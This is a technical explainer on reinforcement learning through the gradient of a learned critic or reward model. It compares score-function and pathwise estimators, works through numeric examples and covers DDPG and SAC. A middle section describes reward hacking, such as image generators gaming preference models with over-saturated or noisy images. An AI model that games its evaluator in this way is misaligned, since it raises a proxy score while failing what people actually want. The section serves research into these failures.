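# Training policies through the gradient of a critic or reward model

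## What does it mean to train a policy through a critic or reward model?

Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by scoring what it does, without showing it the right answer. The network being trained is called the policy, or actor. It takes an input, such as a state, a prompt or random noise, and produces an output, such as an action, a text or an image, which the training procedure scores with a number. Most well-known methods, including those used to train chatbots, use only the score and make high-scoring outputs more likely. Other methods also use the score's slope, which is how much the score would change if the output changed slightly. The training procedure can calculate this slope if a second neural network produces the score, and can then adjust the policy so that its outputs move toward higher scores. Researchers have trained robot controllers, image generators and agents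 inside learned simulations this way.

Training a policy on a scoring network's gradients requires more of the network than training on its scores alone. The scores must be accurate for the outputs the policy produces, and the gradients must correctly indicate which small changes would improve those outputs. The network is usually trained to fit scores, which doesn't directly constrain its gradients.

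### A one-joint arm

In *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) trained policies on more than twenty simulated physics tasks. In one of the simplest, a robot arm with a single joint has to reach a fixed target. The state is six numbers describing the arm's situation, and the action is one number, the torque at the joint. The reward at each step is higher the closer the arm is to the target, minus a small penalty for the action. On a scale where random actions score 0 and a planner with full access to the simulated physics scores 1, the trained policies averaged 0.95.

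A reward covers one step, and the return is the sum of the rewards from now until the end of the attempt. Training aims to maximize the return because a torque that brings the arm closer to its target now may swing it past a moment later. Lillicrap and colleagues discount later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward a hundred steps away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

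The value function is the expected return from a state if the policy doesn't change. The action-value function, or Q-function, is the expected return after applying a particular torque in that state and letting the policy choose every torque after that. Neither function is known directly, so a network called a critic learns to predict one of them from the rewards the arm has collected. A reward model is a network that learns to predict how good a finished output is, usually from human judgments. For example, people might watch pairs of clips of the arm and pick the better reach in each pair. Critics and reward models are both learned evaluators. A learned evaluator should predict the true reward, which is the environment's own reward for a critic and what people actually prefer for a reward model.

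The policy's behavior depends on its weights, and the networks for the arm had about 130,000 of them. A gradient lists how fast some quantity rises as each weight increases. Gradient ascent repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that raises the quantity. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backward through the network from that quantity, multiplying derivatives according to the chain rule.

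This works only if every stage of the computation has a usable slope. Jaeger and Geiger (2023), in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a step function fails even though it is differentiable almost everywhere, because its slope is nearly always zero and so gives neither a direction nor a size for the policy update. A reward of 1 for touching the target and 0 for missing it is a step function. A physical arm also fails, because its motors and joints provide no derivatives at all.

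### Two routes from the score to the weights

Backpropagation can always compute how the policy's output depends on its weights. The difficulty is in working out how the score depends on the output. An invented example with small numbers shows the two ways to handle this.

Suppose the policy has a single weight θ and applies a torque a equal to θ times the distance to the target, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The distance is 2 and θ is 0.5, so the torque averages 1. The score is −(a − 3)², which peaks at a torque of 3.

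A score-function estimator works from sampled torques and their scores. It multiplies each score by the log-probability gradient, which measures how the log-probability of that particular torque changes as θ rises:

score × ∂ log π(a | s) / ∂θ

A torque of 1.5 scores −2.25 and has a log-probability gradient of +4. A torque of 0.5 scores −6.25 and has a gradient of −4. The products are −9 and +25. Their average is +8, so θ should go up, but the two products have opposite signs, and this scatter is the method's main weakness. A critic can reduce the scatter. If it predicts an average score of −4.25 for this state, the first torque did 2 better than expected and the second 2 worse, so both products become +8. Other draws still vary, and a torque of 2 would give +26. The calculation doesn't take into account how the score depends on the torque, so Jaeger and Geiger treat the reward as a constant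 factor in the gradient.

A pathwise estimator differentiates the score with respect to the torque and carries that slope back into the weight:

∂ score / ∂a × ∂a / ∂θ

At a torque of 1, the score rises by 4 per unit of torque and the torque rises by 2 per unit of θ, so a single evaluation gives +8 per unit of θ. At the two sampled torques it would give +6 and +10, which have the same average with far less scatter. The difference grows with the number of action dimensions. For an arm with seven joints, a sampled action still gets one score, while the slope of the score with respect to the action has seven components, one per joint. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, describes this vector signal as more informative than a scalar reward.

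The extra information comes with stricter requirements, which *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) sets out. The score-function estimator needs only a policy whose probabilities vary smoothly with its weights. The score can be discontinuous, and its formula can be unknown. The pathwise estimator needs a score that is differentiable almost everywhere. It also needs randomness that comes from outside the policy, like the noise added to the torque, so that one can hold the noise fixed while θ varies.

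Different fields use different names for the same estimators. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) uses "score function" and "pathwise derivative", and notes that the score-function estimator is also called REINFORCE or likelihood ratio, and the pathwise one stochastic backpropagation. Robotics papers often call the score-function estimator "zeroth-order" and the pathwise estimator "first-order".

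### True or learned, score-function or pathwise

The methods differ in whether the policy trains on the true score or on a network's prediction of it, and in whether the gradient uses the score as a multiplier or passes the score's slope back through the output.

| | Score-function: the score multiplies | Pathwise: the slope passes back |
|---|---|---|
| **True score** | PPO playing a game for the game's own points | A policy trained in a differentiable simulator |
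| **Learned score** | PPO on a reward model, as in chatbot training | DDPG, which follows a critic's slope |

PPO (proximal policy optimization) belongs in every cell of the left column. Its objective, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), multiplies the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one by an estimate of how much better than usual the action turned out. It clips the ratio to remove the incentive for large changes. The algorithm runs the same way whether the reward comes from a game's score or from a reward model.

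Game-playing PPO belongs in the top row even though it normally has a critic. That critic predicts the value of a state and does not take the action as an input, so it has no slope with respect to the action. It serves as the baseline in the worked example above. Many versions also blend its predictions into the estimate of how good an action was, so PPO does not fit the cell perfectly, but the game's actual points keep correcting those predictions.

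Lillicrap and colleagues used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) for the arm. Its critic learns from the environment's rewards, but its policy update doesn't use them directly. The update multiplies the critic's slope with respect to the torque by the torque's slope with respect to the policy's weights. DDPG therefore belongs in the bottom row even when the environment's reward is perfectly accurate. Image generators that train on the slope of a reward model belong in the same cell.

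The top right cell, the least familiar, covers differentiable simulators. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) explains that programmers write the physics of these simulators so that automatic differentiation can run through it. For the arm, such a simulator would give the exact slope of the final distance with respect to an earlier torque, without a critic. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning in Differentiable Multiphysics Simulation* (2024) contrasts this with a world model, a network that learns the dynamics and rewards from data. An actor that trains on slopes through a world model belongs in the bottom row. "True" also needs a qualification here, because a pathwise gradient from a simulator can at best be unbiased for the objective inside the simulation, as *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?"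 Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) notes. If the simulated joint has the wrong friction, the policy gets an exact gradient for an arm that behaves differently from the real one.

The two questions are independent, as a small experiment shows. In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025) trained four Gaussian distributions to maximize the same two-dimensional test function. One used score-function gradients, and the other three used pathwise gradients through the true function, an accurate learned copy and an inaccurate learned copy, respectively. All three pathwise runs had much lower variance than the score-function run, even the one that used the inaccurate copy. The low variance therefore came from the estimator and was not evidence that the updates improved the true function's value. Voelcker and colleagues conclude that pathwise training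 needs either the true function's gradient or a strong learned substitute to make good updates.

People confuse the questions partly because they tend to arise together in practice. The physical world provides no gradients, so pathwise training of a real robot arm requires learning an evaluator first. Jaeger and Geiger observe that when the reward function is itself differentiable, training can use it directly, without learning a Q-function. The terms are also ambiguous. "Actor-critic" covers both algorithms that use the critic only as a baseline and algorithms that follow its gradient, and "policy gradient" covers both columns of the table.

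Game-playing PPO and DDPG differ in both the score and the estimator, so comparing them cannot show which one caused a difference in results. To test whether training through the evaluator's gradient does harm, researchers must keep the learned evaluator the same and change only the estimator.

### Errors in the evaluator

An adversarial example is an input with a small alteration that changes a network's output but nothing relevant about the input. In the standard case, someone adds a perturbation below a fixed size to an image, and a classifier's top answer changes while the visible content stays the same. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) states this case formally.

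An adversarial direction is a change to the output that raises a learned evaluator's score without raising the true reward. Suppose the arm's critic was trained only on torques near 1. The true reward curve is almost straight there, with a slope of 4, so the critic may have learned a straight line. Following that line from 1 to 3 improves the arm's reach. Past 3, the critic's prediction keeps rising while the true reward falls, so increasing the torque becomes an adversarial direction. Unlike the perturbation in an adversarial example, the change need not be small.

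Reward hacking happens when the trained score rises while the thing it should measure stays flat or gets worse. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator using a model of human preference as the reward, and got garish, over-saturated pictures with rising scores. Skalse and colleagues give a stricter, formal definition, summarized in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), in which a stand-in reward is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return.

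Researchers disagree about whether the pathwise route makes reward hacking more likely. One reason to suspect it does is that adversarial examples are usually constructed in a similar way, by following a network's gradient with respect to its input. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) says that optimizing a reward through its gradient is generally more efficient but carries a higher risk of hacking. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), a generator trained on a reward model's gradients raised its score quickly but learned to produce over-detailed images full of high-frequency noise. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), by contrast, argues that ignoring an available gradient throws away useful information.

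Reward hacking can also occur when training doesn't use the reward's gradient. Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead and still found hacking under every reward they tried. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a study of policy-gradient training, gives the general condition that hacking can occur whenever the proxy reward ranks some bad output above the best one. The kind of output may also matter. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that an agent in an environment cannot give a reward model arbitrary inputs, because it has to bring about the misleading observations through its actions. An image generator, by contrast, directly produces the pixels that the reward model reads.

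The other disagreement is about what such policies come to pursue. Some AI safety researchers argue that reward only strengthens or weakens what a policy has already done, so a trained agent need not end up wanting reward. That description fits training where the score scales the update from each sampled output. It fits less obviously when each update follows the gradient of the evaluator's score, and people disagree about whether this makes a policy any more likely to pursue that score for its own sake.

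## How do the two gradient estimators work, and when do they agree?

In the one-joint arm example, both estimators averaged +8 per unit of θ, although one used only the score and the other only its slope. They agree because both estimate the gradient of the expected score. Their derivations differ, so they need different information from the evaluator and different numbers of samples.

Let f(a) be the score of an action a, and let p(a; θ) be the probability density that the policy gives to that action when its weight is θ. The expected score is

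F(θ) = ∫ p(a; θ) f(a) da

Training needs the derivative ∂F/∂θ. The integral F over all possible actions cannot be evaluated, so training has to estimate this derivative from sampled actions.

### Deriving the score-function estimator

The weight θ appears only in the density, so the derivative acts only on the density:

∂F/∂θ = ∫ f(a) × ∂p(a; θ)/∂θ da

This is not yet something that sampling can estimate. The term ∂p/∂θ is negative for actions that become less likely, so it is not a probability density and nobody can draw actions from it. The log-derivative trick solves this. By the chain rule, ∂ log p/∂θ equals ∂p/∂θ divided by p, so p × ∂ log p/∂θ can replace ∂p/∂θ:

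∂F/∂θ = ∫ p(a; θ) f(a) × ∂ log p(a; θ)/∂θ da = E[ f(a) × ∂ log p(a; θ)/∂θ ]

The result is an average over the policy's actions, so we can estimate it by sampling from the policy. For a Gaussian policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gradient of the log-probability of an action a with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ².

The same algebra explains why subtracting a constant baseline from every score changes the variance of the gradient estimate but not its average. Probabilities always add up to 1, so the log-probability gradient averages to zero.

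The derivation never differentiates f. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) point out in their survey, *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, that the estimator uses only the final value of the score, so it works with discrete functions, physical simulators and graphics engines. However, the policy's probabilities must be smooth, and a small change in the weights must not make new actions possible.

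One policy that breaks this condition picks an action uniformly between 0 and θ, with a score equal to the action. The expected score is θ/2, so the true gradient is +½. The log-density is −log θ, and its derivative is −1/θ. The estimator multiplies the score by this derivative, so it averages −½, which has the wrong sign. The error arises because raising θ adds actions just above the old limit, which the old policy never samples. Gaussian policies avoid this problem because they give every action a positive probability density.

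### Deriving the pathwise estimator

The pathwise derivation starts by separating the randomness from the weights. Instead of drawing a from a distribution that depends on θ, draw a noise value ε from a fixed distribution and compute the action from it. For a Gaussian policy,

a = μ(θ) + σε, with ε drawn from a standard Gaussian

The actions have the same distribution as before, so the expected score is unchanged, but θ has moved out of the density and into the argument of f:

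F(θ) = E[ f(μ(θ) + σε) ]

The average now runs over ε, whose distribution doesn't depend on θ. The derivative can therefore move inside the average, and the chain rule gives

∂F/∂θ = E[ f′(a) × ∂μ/∂θ ]

where f′ is the slope of the score. If the policy also learns its noise level σ, the derivative of the action with respect to σ is ε, and the same method works.

This estimator needs a differentiable path from noise to action, which Gaussians have. Mohamed and colleagues note that the usual way of sampling a Gamma distribution lacks one because it draws candidates and rejects some of them, although there are ways to recover the derivative indirectly. Discrete outputs, such as words, have no differentiable path.

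The pathwise estimator also requires more of the score than differentiability almost everywhere, which even a step function has. Suh and colleagues prove that this estimator is correct on average when the per-step cost is continuously differentiable and the dynamics are locally Lipschitz, meaning their steepness is bounded near any point. Their corresponding proof for the score-function estimator allows jumps in both the cost and the dynamics.

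### Why the two averages are equal

Both derivations start from F(θ), so the two averages must match whenever both are valid. A direct proof is more useful because it shows exactly where they can differ.

Take a policy that adds noise u to a mean μ, and let ν(u) be the density of the noise. Moving the mean shifts the whole distribution without changing its shape, so the log-probability gradient with respect to μ is −ν′(u)/ν(u). The score-function average is then

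E[ f(a) × ∂ log p/∂μ ] = −∫ f(μ + u) ν′(u) du

Integration by parts moves the derivative from the noise density onto the score:

−∫ f(μ + u) ν′(u) du = −[ f(μ + u) ν(u) ] + ∫ f′(μ + u) ν(u) du

The bracketed term, evaluated at plus and minus infinity, is zero as long as the noise density falls off faster than the score grows. Gaussian noise meets this condition for any ordinary score. The remaining integral is E[ f′(a) ], the pathwise average. Multiplying both sides by ∂μ/∂θ gives the gradient with respect to the weights.

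Asadulaev and colleagues restate this result as a lemma and credit it to a 2012 paper by Michael Fairbank and Eduardo Alonso on value-gradient learning. Fairbank and Alonso had already linked the families of methods in a noise-free setting in their 2011 paper, *The Local Optimality of Reinforcement Learning by Value Gradients*. They proved that when a policy always takes the action its value function rates highest, gradient ascent on the total reward can give the same weight update as training the value function to have the correct gradients.

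The two estimators are equal only on average. For the arm, we can calculate the spread of single-sample estimates exactly. Both estimators average +8, but the pathwise estimate has a standard deviation of 2, while the score-function estimate has a standard deviation of about 22, or about 12 with the baseline.

The equality means that both methods climb the same function of the mean action, the evaluator's score averaged over the policy's noise. Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, define this smoothed evaluator as the average of f(x + σw) over Gaussian noise w, and note that it has a gradient everywhere even if f does not. As σ goes to zero, the smoothed gradient approaches the gradient of f itself, and for a critic this limit is the deterministic policy gradient that DDPG uses. A policy with no noise has no density to differentiate, so only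 the pathwise estimator applies, and it follows the gradient of f itself.

### A ripple in the evaluator

Pathwise training can seem more sensitive to small errors in a learned evaluator because it uses the evaluator's slope, and an error that barely changes the evaluator's output can change its slope a lot. An invented example shows how much of this sensitivity comes from the estimator.

Suppose the true reward is −a², which is best at a = 0, and a learned evaluator reproduces it with a small ripple:

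f(a) = −a² + 0.2 sin(50a)

The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.2, so the evaluator would look fairly accurate on a test of its predictions. The evaluator's slope is −2a + 10 cos(50a), where −2a is the true slope and the second term comes from the ripple. The ripple's slope reaches 10 in either direction, while the true slope is −2 at a = 1 and stays smaller than 10 in size for any action between −5 and 5. At a = 1 the evaluator's slope is +7.6, so a policy without noise that starts there moves away from the best action and stops at a false peak near 1.03, one of about 80 such peaks.

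Now add Gaussian noise to the action. Averaging a sine wave over Gaussian noise leaves a sine wave of the same frequency with a smaller height. Here the height shrinks by a factor of exp(−1250σ²), so the smoothed evaluator is

F(μ) = −μ² − σ² + 0.2 exp(−1250σ²) sin(50μ)

| Noise (σ) | Share of the ripple left | Slope of the smoothed evaluator at μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | +7.6 |
| 0.01 | 88% | +6.5 |
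| 0.03 | 32% | +1.1 |
| 0.05 | 4% | −1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004% | −2.0 |

In every row with noise, each estimator averages to the slope shown, so the choice of estimator makes no difference on average. The amount of noise determines whether the policy follows the ripple. With noise of 0.01, both score-function and pathwise training climb it. With noise of 0.1, the noise multiplies the ripple by exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004, and both move toward the true optimum.

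The choice of estimator does affect how many samples are needed, and here the pathwise estimator needs more. With noise of 0.1, single pathwise estimates at μ = 1 have a standard deviation of about 7.1, because each one includes the full slope of the ripple at the sampled action. For score-function estimates with a baseline, the standard deviation is about 3.2. To get the standard error down to 0.2, a tenth of the true slope, the pathwise estimator needs about 1,250 samples and the score-function estimator about 250. Mohamed and colleagues found the same pattern for cos(kx), where the pathwise variance grew with k and could exceed that of the score-function estimator. They add that in machine learning the function is usually learned, so the better estimator can change during training.

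Noise removes evaluator errors that are narrow compared with the noise, but not broad ones. In an extreme case, the arm's critic extended a straight line beyond the torques in its training data. Averaging a straight line over symmetric noise gives the same line, so no amount of Gaussian noise would correct the error, and both estimators would follow it.

Noise also blurs real features of the reward landscape. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) describes a trade-off in which too little noise leaves the landscape rough and too much removes the optimum. For example, if an action earns a reward only inside a window 0.1 wide, a policy centered on that window with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 collects the reward only 38% of the time.

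A policy that learns its own noise level may also lose this protection during training. The smoothed score above contains the term −σ², so reducing the noise improves the objective unless another part of it rewards randomness. By the time the noise has dropped from 0.1 to 0.03, the slope at μ = 1 has the wrong sign again.

### Why the number of dimensions matters

The ripple example had a very uneven score and only one action dimension, but pathwise estimation has its greatest advantage when the score is smooth and the output has many dimensions.

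The simplest such score is a linear function of a d-dimensional action, f(a) = g · a. Its gradient is g everywhere, so a single pathwise sample gives g exactly for any d.

For the score-function estimator, let the policy add independent Gaussian noise to each dimension, and subtract the average score as a baseline. What remains of the score is σ(g · ε), and the log-probability gradient is ε/σ. The noise level cancels, and each sample gives

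(g · ε) ε

This averages g, as it should. But every sample points along its own random noise vector ε, because the score contributes only a single number that stretches, shrinks or flips that vector. The average squared length of a sample is (d + 2)|g|². The true gradient accounts for one |g|² of this, and the other (d + 1)|g|² is scatter. Averaging N samples divides the scatter by N, so the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about

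1 / √(1 + (d + 1)/N)

A cosine of 1 means the two gradient estimates point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. With 256 samples, the cosine is 0.99 for a robot arm with 6 action dimensions, but 0.05 for 100,000 dimensions, roughly the number of values in a 180-by-180 color image. Raising the cosine to 0.9 in the larger case would take about 426,000 samples.

Training can still work with a cosine of 0.05, because the estimate points uphill on average. But the estimate is about 20 times as long as the true gradient, and nearly all of that length is noise, so training needs many small steps. The pathwise estimator is more precise, but if g includes errors from a learned evaluator, one pathwise sample reproduces those errors as exactly as the rest of g.

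General bounds show the same contrast. Suh and colleagues bound the variance of the score-function estimator by a quantity proportional to the number of steps times the number of dimensions, divided by σ² times the number of samples. This bound does not depend on how steep the score is. Mohamed and colleagues cite a bound for the pathwise estimator under Gaussian noise that grows with the square of the score's steepest slope but does not depend on the number of dimensions. They explain that the estimators differ because differentiation picks out only the parts of the score that a given parameter affects, while the score-function estimator multiplies by the whole score.

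Suh and colleagues tested the effect of steepness by optimizing a sequence of 200 pushes in a simulator that models contact between objects as a spring. The pathwise estimator did better with a soft spring (stiffness 10), and the score-function estimator did better with a stiff one (stiffness 1,000). Moderate slopes multiplied over many time steps can have the same effect as a steep slope.

### When the score has a step

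So far the two estimators have differed only in their variance. A jump in the score makes their averages differ too, and more samples don't remove this difference.

Suppose the arm gets a reward of 1 for any torque of 1.5 or more and 0 otherwise, and its torque averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. It succeeds 16% of the time, and the true gradient of its success rate with respect to average torque is about 0.48. The slope of the reward is zero at every torque the policy could sample, so the pathwise estimate is zero and the policy never improves. The score-function estimator gives 0.48 on average. This average is positive because only successful torques contribute and all of them lie above the mean.

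The proof by integration by parts assumed that f has no jumps. A jump of height 1 adds a term equal to the noise density at the jump, which here is 0.48. This term is the entire gradient, and the pathwise estimator leaves it out.

Suh and colleagues point out that the pathwise samples in such a case also have zero variance, so anyone who judged the two estimators by variance alone would conclude that the pathwise one was perfect.

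Replacing the step with a steep ramp makes the pathwise estimator correct on average but often doesn't help in practice. If the reward rises from 0 to 1 over a torque range of 0.001, the slope on the ramp is 1,000, but only about one sample in 2,000 lands there. A batch of 256 samples misses the ramp about 88% of the time and gives a gradient estimate of zero with no scatter. If one sample lands on the ramp, the estimate is about eight times too large. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias", because the estimator looks biased at any realistic sample size. This matters for learned evaluators, since a neural network with smooth components has no true jumps but can be very steep.

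Their simulations suggest that the problem can affect which solution training finds, and how fast. In one task, a policy with 21 parameters moved a paddle to bounce balls toward a target. The outcome is discontinuous at the paddle's edges. At the end of training, the policy trained with pathwise gradients still missed many of the balls, while the one trained with score-function gradients had learned to return them from a range of starting positions.

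Suh and colleagues propose mixing the two estimates and relying on the score-function estimate whenever the two differ too much. Their disagreement thus serves as a test for jumps, but the test is insensitive because the score-function estimate is noisy. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* instead compares the variation in the scores to the variation in the slopes. If a smooth function's scores vary a lot across the samples, its slopes must be large on average or vary too. For the arm's step reward, the scores vary but the slopes are all zero, so the reward fails the test and the method uses the score-function estimate.

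The same study also questions how often jumps cause trouble. On standard simulated robotics tasks, it gave more weight at each time step to the estimator with lower variance, without checking for jumps, and got strong results. It concludes that controlling variance mattered more in these tasks than the bias from jumps and steep ramps. The failures that Suh and colleagues saw were in small systems that they chose for their collisions and friction.

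Another way to handle a step reward is to train a critic on it and follow the critic's slope, since the critic is a smooth network. Na and Lee tried this on a task with one state and one action that rewarded only actions in a narrow band around 0.5. The critic that DDPG learned varied irregularly across the range of actions. Its slopes were nonzero, but they were so noisy and unstable that they could not reliably guide the policy to the rewarded band.

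### Four Gaussians on a test function

Voelcker and colleagues compared the estimators directly when they introduced their algorithm REPPO. They trained four Gaussian distributions to maximize the six-hump camel function, a standard two-dimensional test for optimization methods. All four started near the global maximum, because the aim was to compare how smoothly they converged rather than whether they could escape a local maximum. Each run drew five samples per step.

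The two pathwise runs on learned copies used small networks as evaluators, each with three layers of 16 units. The accurate one was trained on 1,024 points from the function and the inaccurate one on only 32. The score-function run was the only one with high variance, and it could fail to reach the optimum. The number of samples largely explains this. For a linear score in two dimensions, five samples give a cosine of only about 0.79.

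More samples would have made the run on the 32-point copy even steadier, but would not have brought its gradient closer to the true function's. A score-function estimator scored by the same inaccurate copy would have had the same average error and more variance. However, the score-function run in the experiment used the true function, so the experiment does not test whether one estimator works better than the other with an inaccurate evaluator.

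The setup also somewhat favored the pathwise runs, because Voelcker and colleagues chose a step size at which the pathwise run on the true function learned reliably. They report that the score-function run converged more reliably with smaller steps but needed much more computation. Subtracting a running average of the scores as a baseline considerably reduced the score-function run's variance, but a larger step size or fewer samples still easily destabilized it.

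Another experiment reused one set of samples for eight updates in a row, as PPO does to save data. This requires weighting each sample by PPO's probability ratio, which made the score-function estimator's variance much higher. Clipping the ratio prevented the worst failures but didn't reduce the variance much. A pathwise update doesn't need the ratio, because it can draw fresh actions from the current policy and differentiate the learned evaluator with respect to them.

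On simulated robot tasks, Voelcker and colleagues tested a version of REPPO that kept the learned critic but replaced the pathwise update with a score-function one. They report that this was a strong improvement over PPO's clipped objective, and suggest it for policies that have no differentiable path from noise to action. A learned critic can therefore be useful even when the policy update doesn't use its gradient, although the update still depends on the critic's values being accurate.

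## How do DDPG and SAC train an actor through a learned critic?

DDPG and SAC jointly train a critic network, which predicts the return from a state and an action, and an actor network, which learns by following the critic's gradient with respect to the action. Without the actor, a policy with continuous actions would have to solve an optimization problem at every time step to find the action with the highest predicted return. A grid of actions soon becomes too large to search. Lillicrap and colleagues give the example of an arm with seven joints, where allowing only three torques per joint already produces 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. The actor avoids this search by outputting an action directly.

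### The deterministic policy gradient theorem

Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, supplied the theory behind this kind of training. They consider a policy μ without noise, which maps each state s to a single action μ(s). Let J be the policy's expected discounted return and Q its true action-value function. They proved that

∇θ J = E[ ∇θ μ(s) × ∇a Q(s, a) ], with the slope of Q taken at a = μ(s)

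The action gradient ∇a Q measures how fast the return would rise if the policy changed its action slightly in state s and then acted as usual. ∇θ μ(s) measures how fast that action changes with each weight. The average is over the states the policy visits, with later visits discounted.

The formula seems to leave something out, because changing the policy also changes which states it visits. To see why no extra term appears, write the value of a state as V(s) = Q(s, μ(s)). A change in θ alters the action in s, and it alters the policy in every later state:

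∇θ V(s) = ∇θ μ(s) × ∇a Q(s, a) + γ E[ ∇θ V(s′) ]

s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Substituting the same equation for V(s′), then for the value of each later state, leaves a discounted sum of action terms, which is the theorem. Q already includes the effect of an action on the states that follow it. According to Silver and colleagues, researchers had previously believed that this gradient did not exist or that computing it required a model of the environment.

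The same formula is the limit of the ordinary policy gradient as the policy's noise shrinks. In each state, as in the previous section, the score-function gradient averages the slope of Q over the noisy actions, which approach μ(s). The noise also affects later steps, so the Q-function and the visited states depend on it too, but both approach those of the noiseless policy. Silver and colleagues proved this limit for a wide class of noise distributions.

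Although the averages converge, Silver and colleagues note that the variance of score-function estimates for a Gaussian policy grows in proportion to 1/σ² as σ shrinks. An exact baseline cancelled this factor in the previous section's linear example, but real returns also vary because of later events, and a baseline that depends only on the state cannot remove that variation. In a one-state problem with a quadratic cost and 50 action dimensions, Silver and colleagues' deterministic method beat its stochastic counterpart by several orders of magnitude.

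The formula doesn't average over actions, so training can also use states that a different, noisier policy visited, without reweighting for that policy's choices. This reuse is an approximation because it drops a term for how Q changes with the actor's weights.

### When a learned critic gives the right gradient

The theorem uses the true Q, which nobody has. Silver and colleagues warn that the slope of a learned critic may not even point uphill. They give two conditions that together make the resulting policy gradient exact:

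- The critic's slope at the policy's action equals ∇θ μ(s)ᵀ w, where w is a list of critic weights, one for each policy weight.
- The weights w minimize the mean squared error between the critic's slope and the true slope.

They call such a critic compatible with the policy. Its slope can be wrong in every state and still give the correct policy gradient. For the one-weight arm, the average torque is θ times the distance to the target. The torque's slope with respect to θ is therefore the distance, and a compatible critic has a slope of w times the distance. Suppose the arm is equally often at distance 2, where the true slope is 4, and at distance 1, where it is 1. The least-squares fit is w = 1.8, which gives slopes of 3.6 and 1.8. The policy gradient multiplies each slope by the distance, so the critic gives (2 × 3.6 + 1 × 1.8) / 2 = 4.5, and the true slopes give (2 × 4 + 1 × 1) / 2 = 4.5.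 The errors cancel because a least-squares fit makes them average to zero once each is multiplied by the quantity used in the fit, here the distance, and the policy gradient multiplies the slopes by that same quantity.

Sutton and colleagues (1999) derived an earlier result of the same form for score-function training, in which the critic must minimize its error in values. Rewards provide evidence about values but no direct evidence about slopes. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this and fit their critics to values, reasoning that a smooth critic with accurate values will have roughly accurate slopes. That reasoning fails for the ripple in the previous section.

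Deep critics generally meet neither condition. Their slopes are nonlinear functions of weights that have no fixed relation to the policy's weights, and training fits their values rather than their slopes. Silver and colleagues discussed this problem in NFQCA, an earlier algorithm with a neural actor and a neural critic. They called the critic "incompatible" with the actor and considered it unclear how the two would interact. DDPG has the same structure, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, and evidence that it works has to come from experiments.

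### DDPG step by step

DDPG keeps four networks: a critic Q, an actor μ, and a slowly changing copy of each, Q′ and μ′. At every time step it does the following.

1. **Act.** Apply the action a = μ(s) + noise, and observe the reward r and the next state s′. The noise is correlated over time, so that a push lasts long enough to move a joint that has inertia.
2. **Store.** Put (s, a, r, s′) in the replay buffer, a large memory that discards its oldest entries when full.
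3. **Sample.** Draw a random batch from the buffer. Consecutive moments resemble each other, and random draws break up that similarity.
4. **Compute the critic's targets.** For each transition, y = r + γ Q′(s′, μ′(s′)).
5. **Update the critic.** Reduce the average of (y − Q(s, a))².
6. **Update the actor.** Move θ along the average of ∇θ μ(s) × ∇a Q(s, a), with the slope taken at a = μ(s).
7. **Update the copies.** Set each copy's weights to τ times the current network's weights plus (1 − τ) times their old values, with τ much smaller than 1.

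The target in step 4 is one observed reward plus a prediction of the rewards that follow. The critic helps produce its own targets, so errors can compound until training diverges. DDPG uses the slow copies to prevent this. Without them, Lillicrap and colleagues got very poor results in many environments, and they needed copies of both networks to train the critic consistently. SAC later used the same method with τ = 0.005. At that rate, a copy closes half the gap to a fixed network in about 140 updates.

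Suppose a stored transition has a torque of 1.4 and a reward of −0.5, and the copies predict a return of −10 from the next state. The target is then −0.5 + 0.99 × (−10) = −10.4. If the critic predicts −9.4 for that torque, step 5 lowers the prediction. Step 6 uses the same state but replaces the stored torque with the current actor's output, say 1.0, and differentiates the critic there. The reward for a torque of 1.4 therefore affects the actor only by changing the critic's slope near 1.0.

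### SAC's actor update

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, kept the replay buffer and the slow copies but made the policy itself random. For each state, SAC's actor outputs a mean m and a standard deviation σ for every action dimension. The action is

a = tanh(m(s) + σ(s)ε), with ε drawn from a standard Gaussian

The tanh function squashes the result into the range from −1 to 1, because real motors have limits. The actor maximizes

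E[ Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s) ]

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its actions are. The temperature α weights entropy relative to return, and the critic's targets include the same entropy bonus for later steps. Squashing changes the density of the actions, so log π is the Gaussian's log-density minus the sum of log(1 − aᵢ²) over the action dimensions.

Holding ε fixed and differentiating gives the gradient for one sampled action:

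∇θ a × ( ∇a Q(s, a) − α ∇a log π(a | s) ) − α ∇θ log π(a | s)

The critic's slope moves the action toward a higher predicted return, and the slope of −α log π moves it away from actions that the policy already favors. The last term treats the action as fixed and averages to zero, for the same reason that a constant baseline does not change the average score-function gradient. The factor ∇θ a includes the slope of tanh, 1 − a², which shrinks the gradient to about 8% of its size at an action of 0.96.

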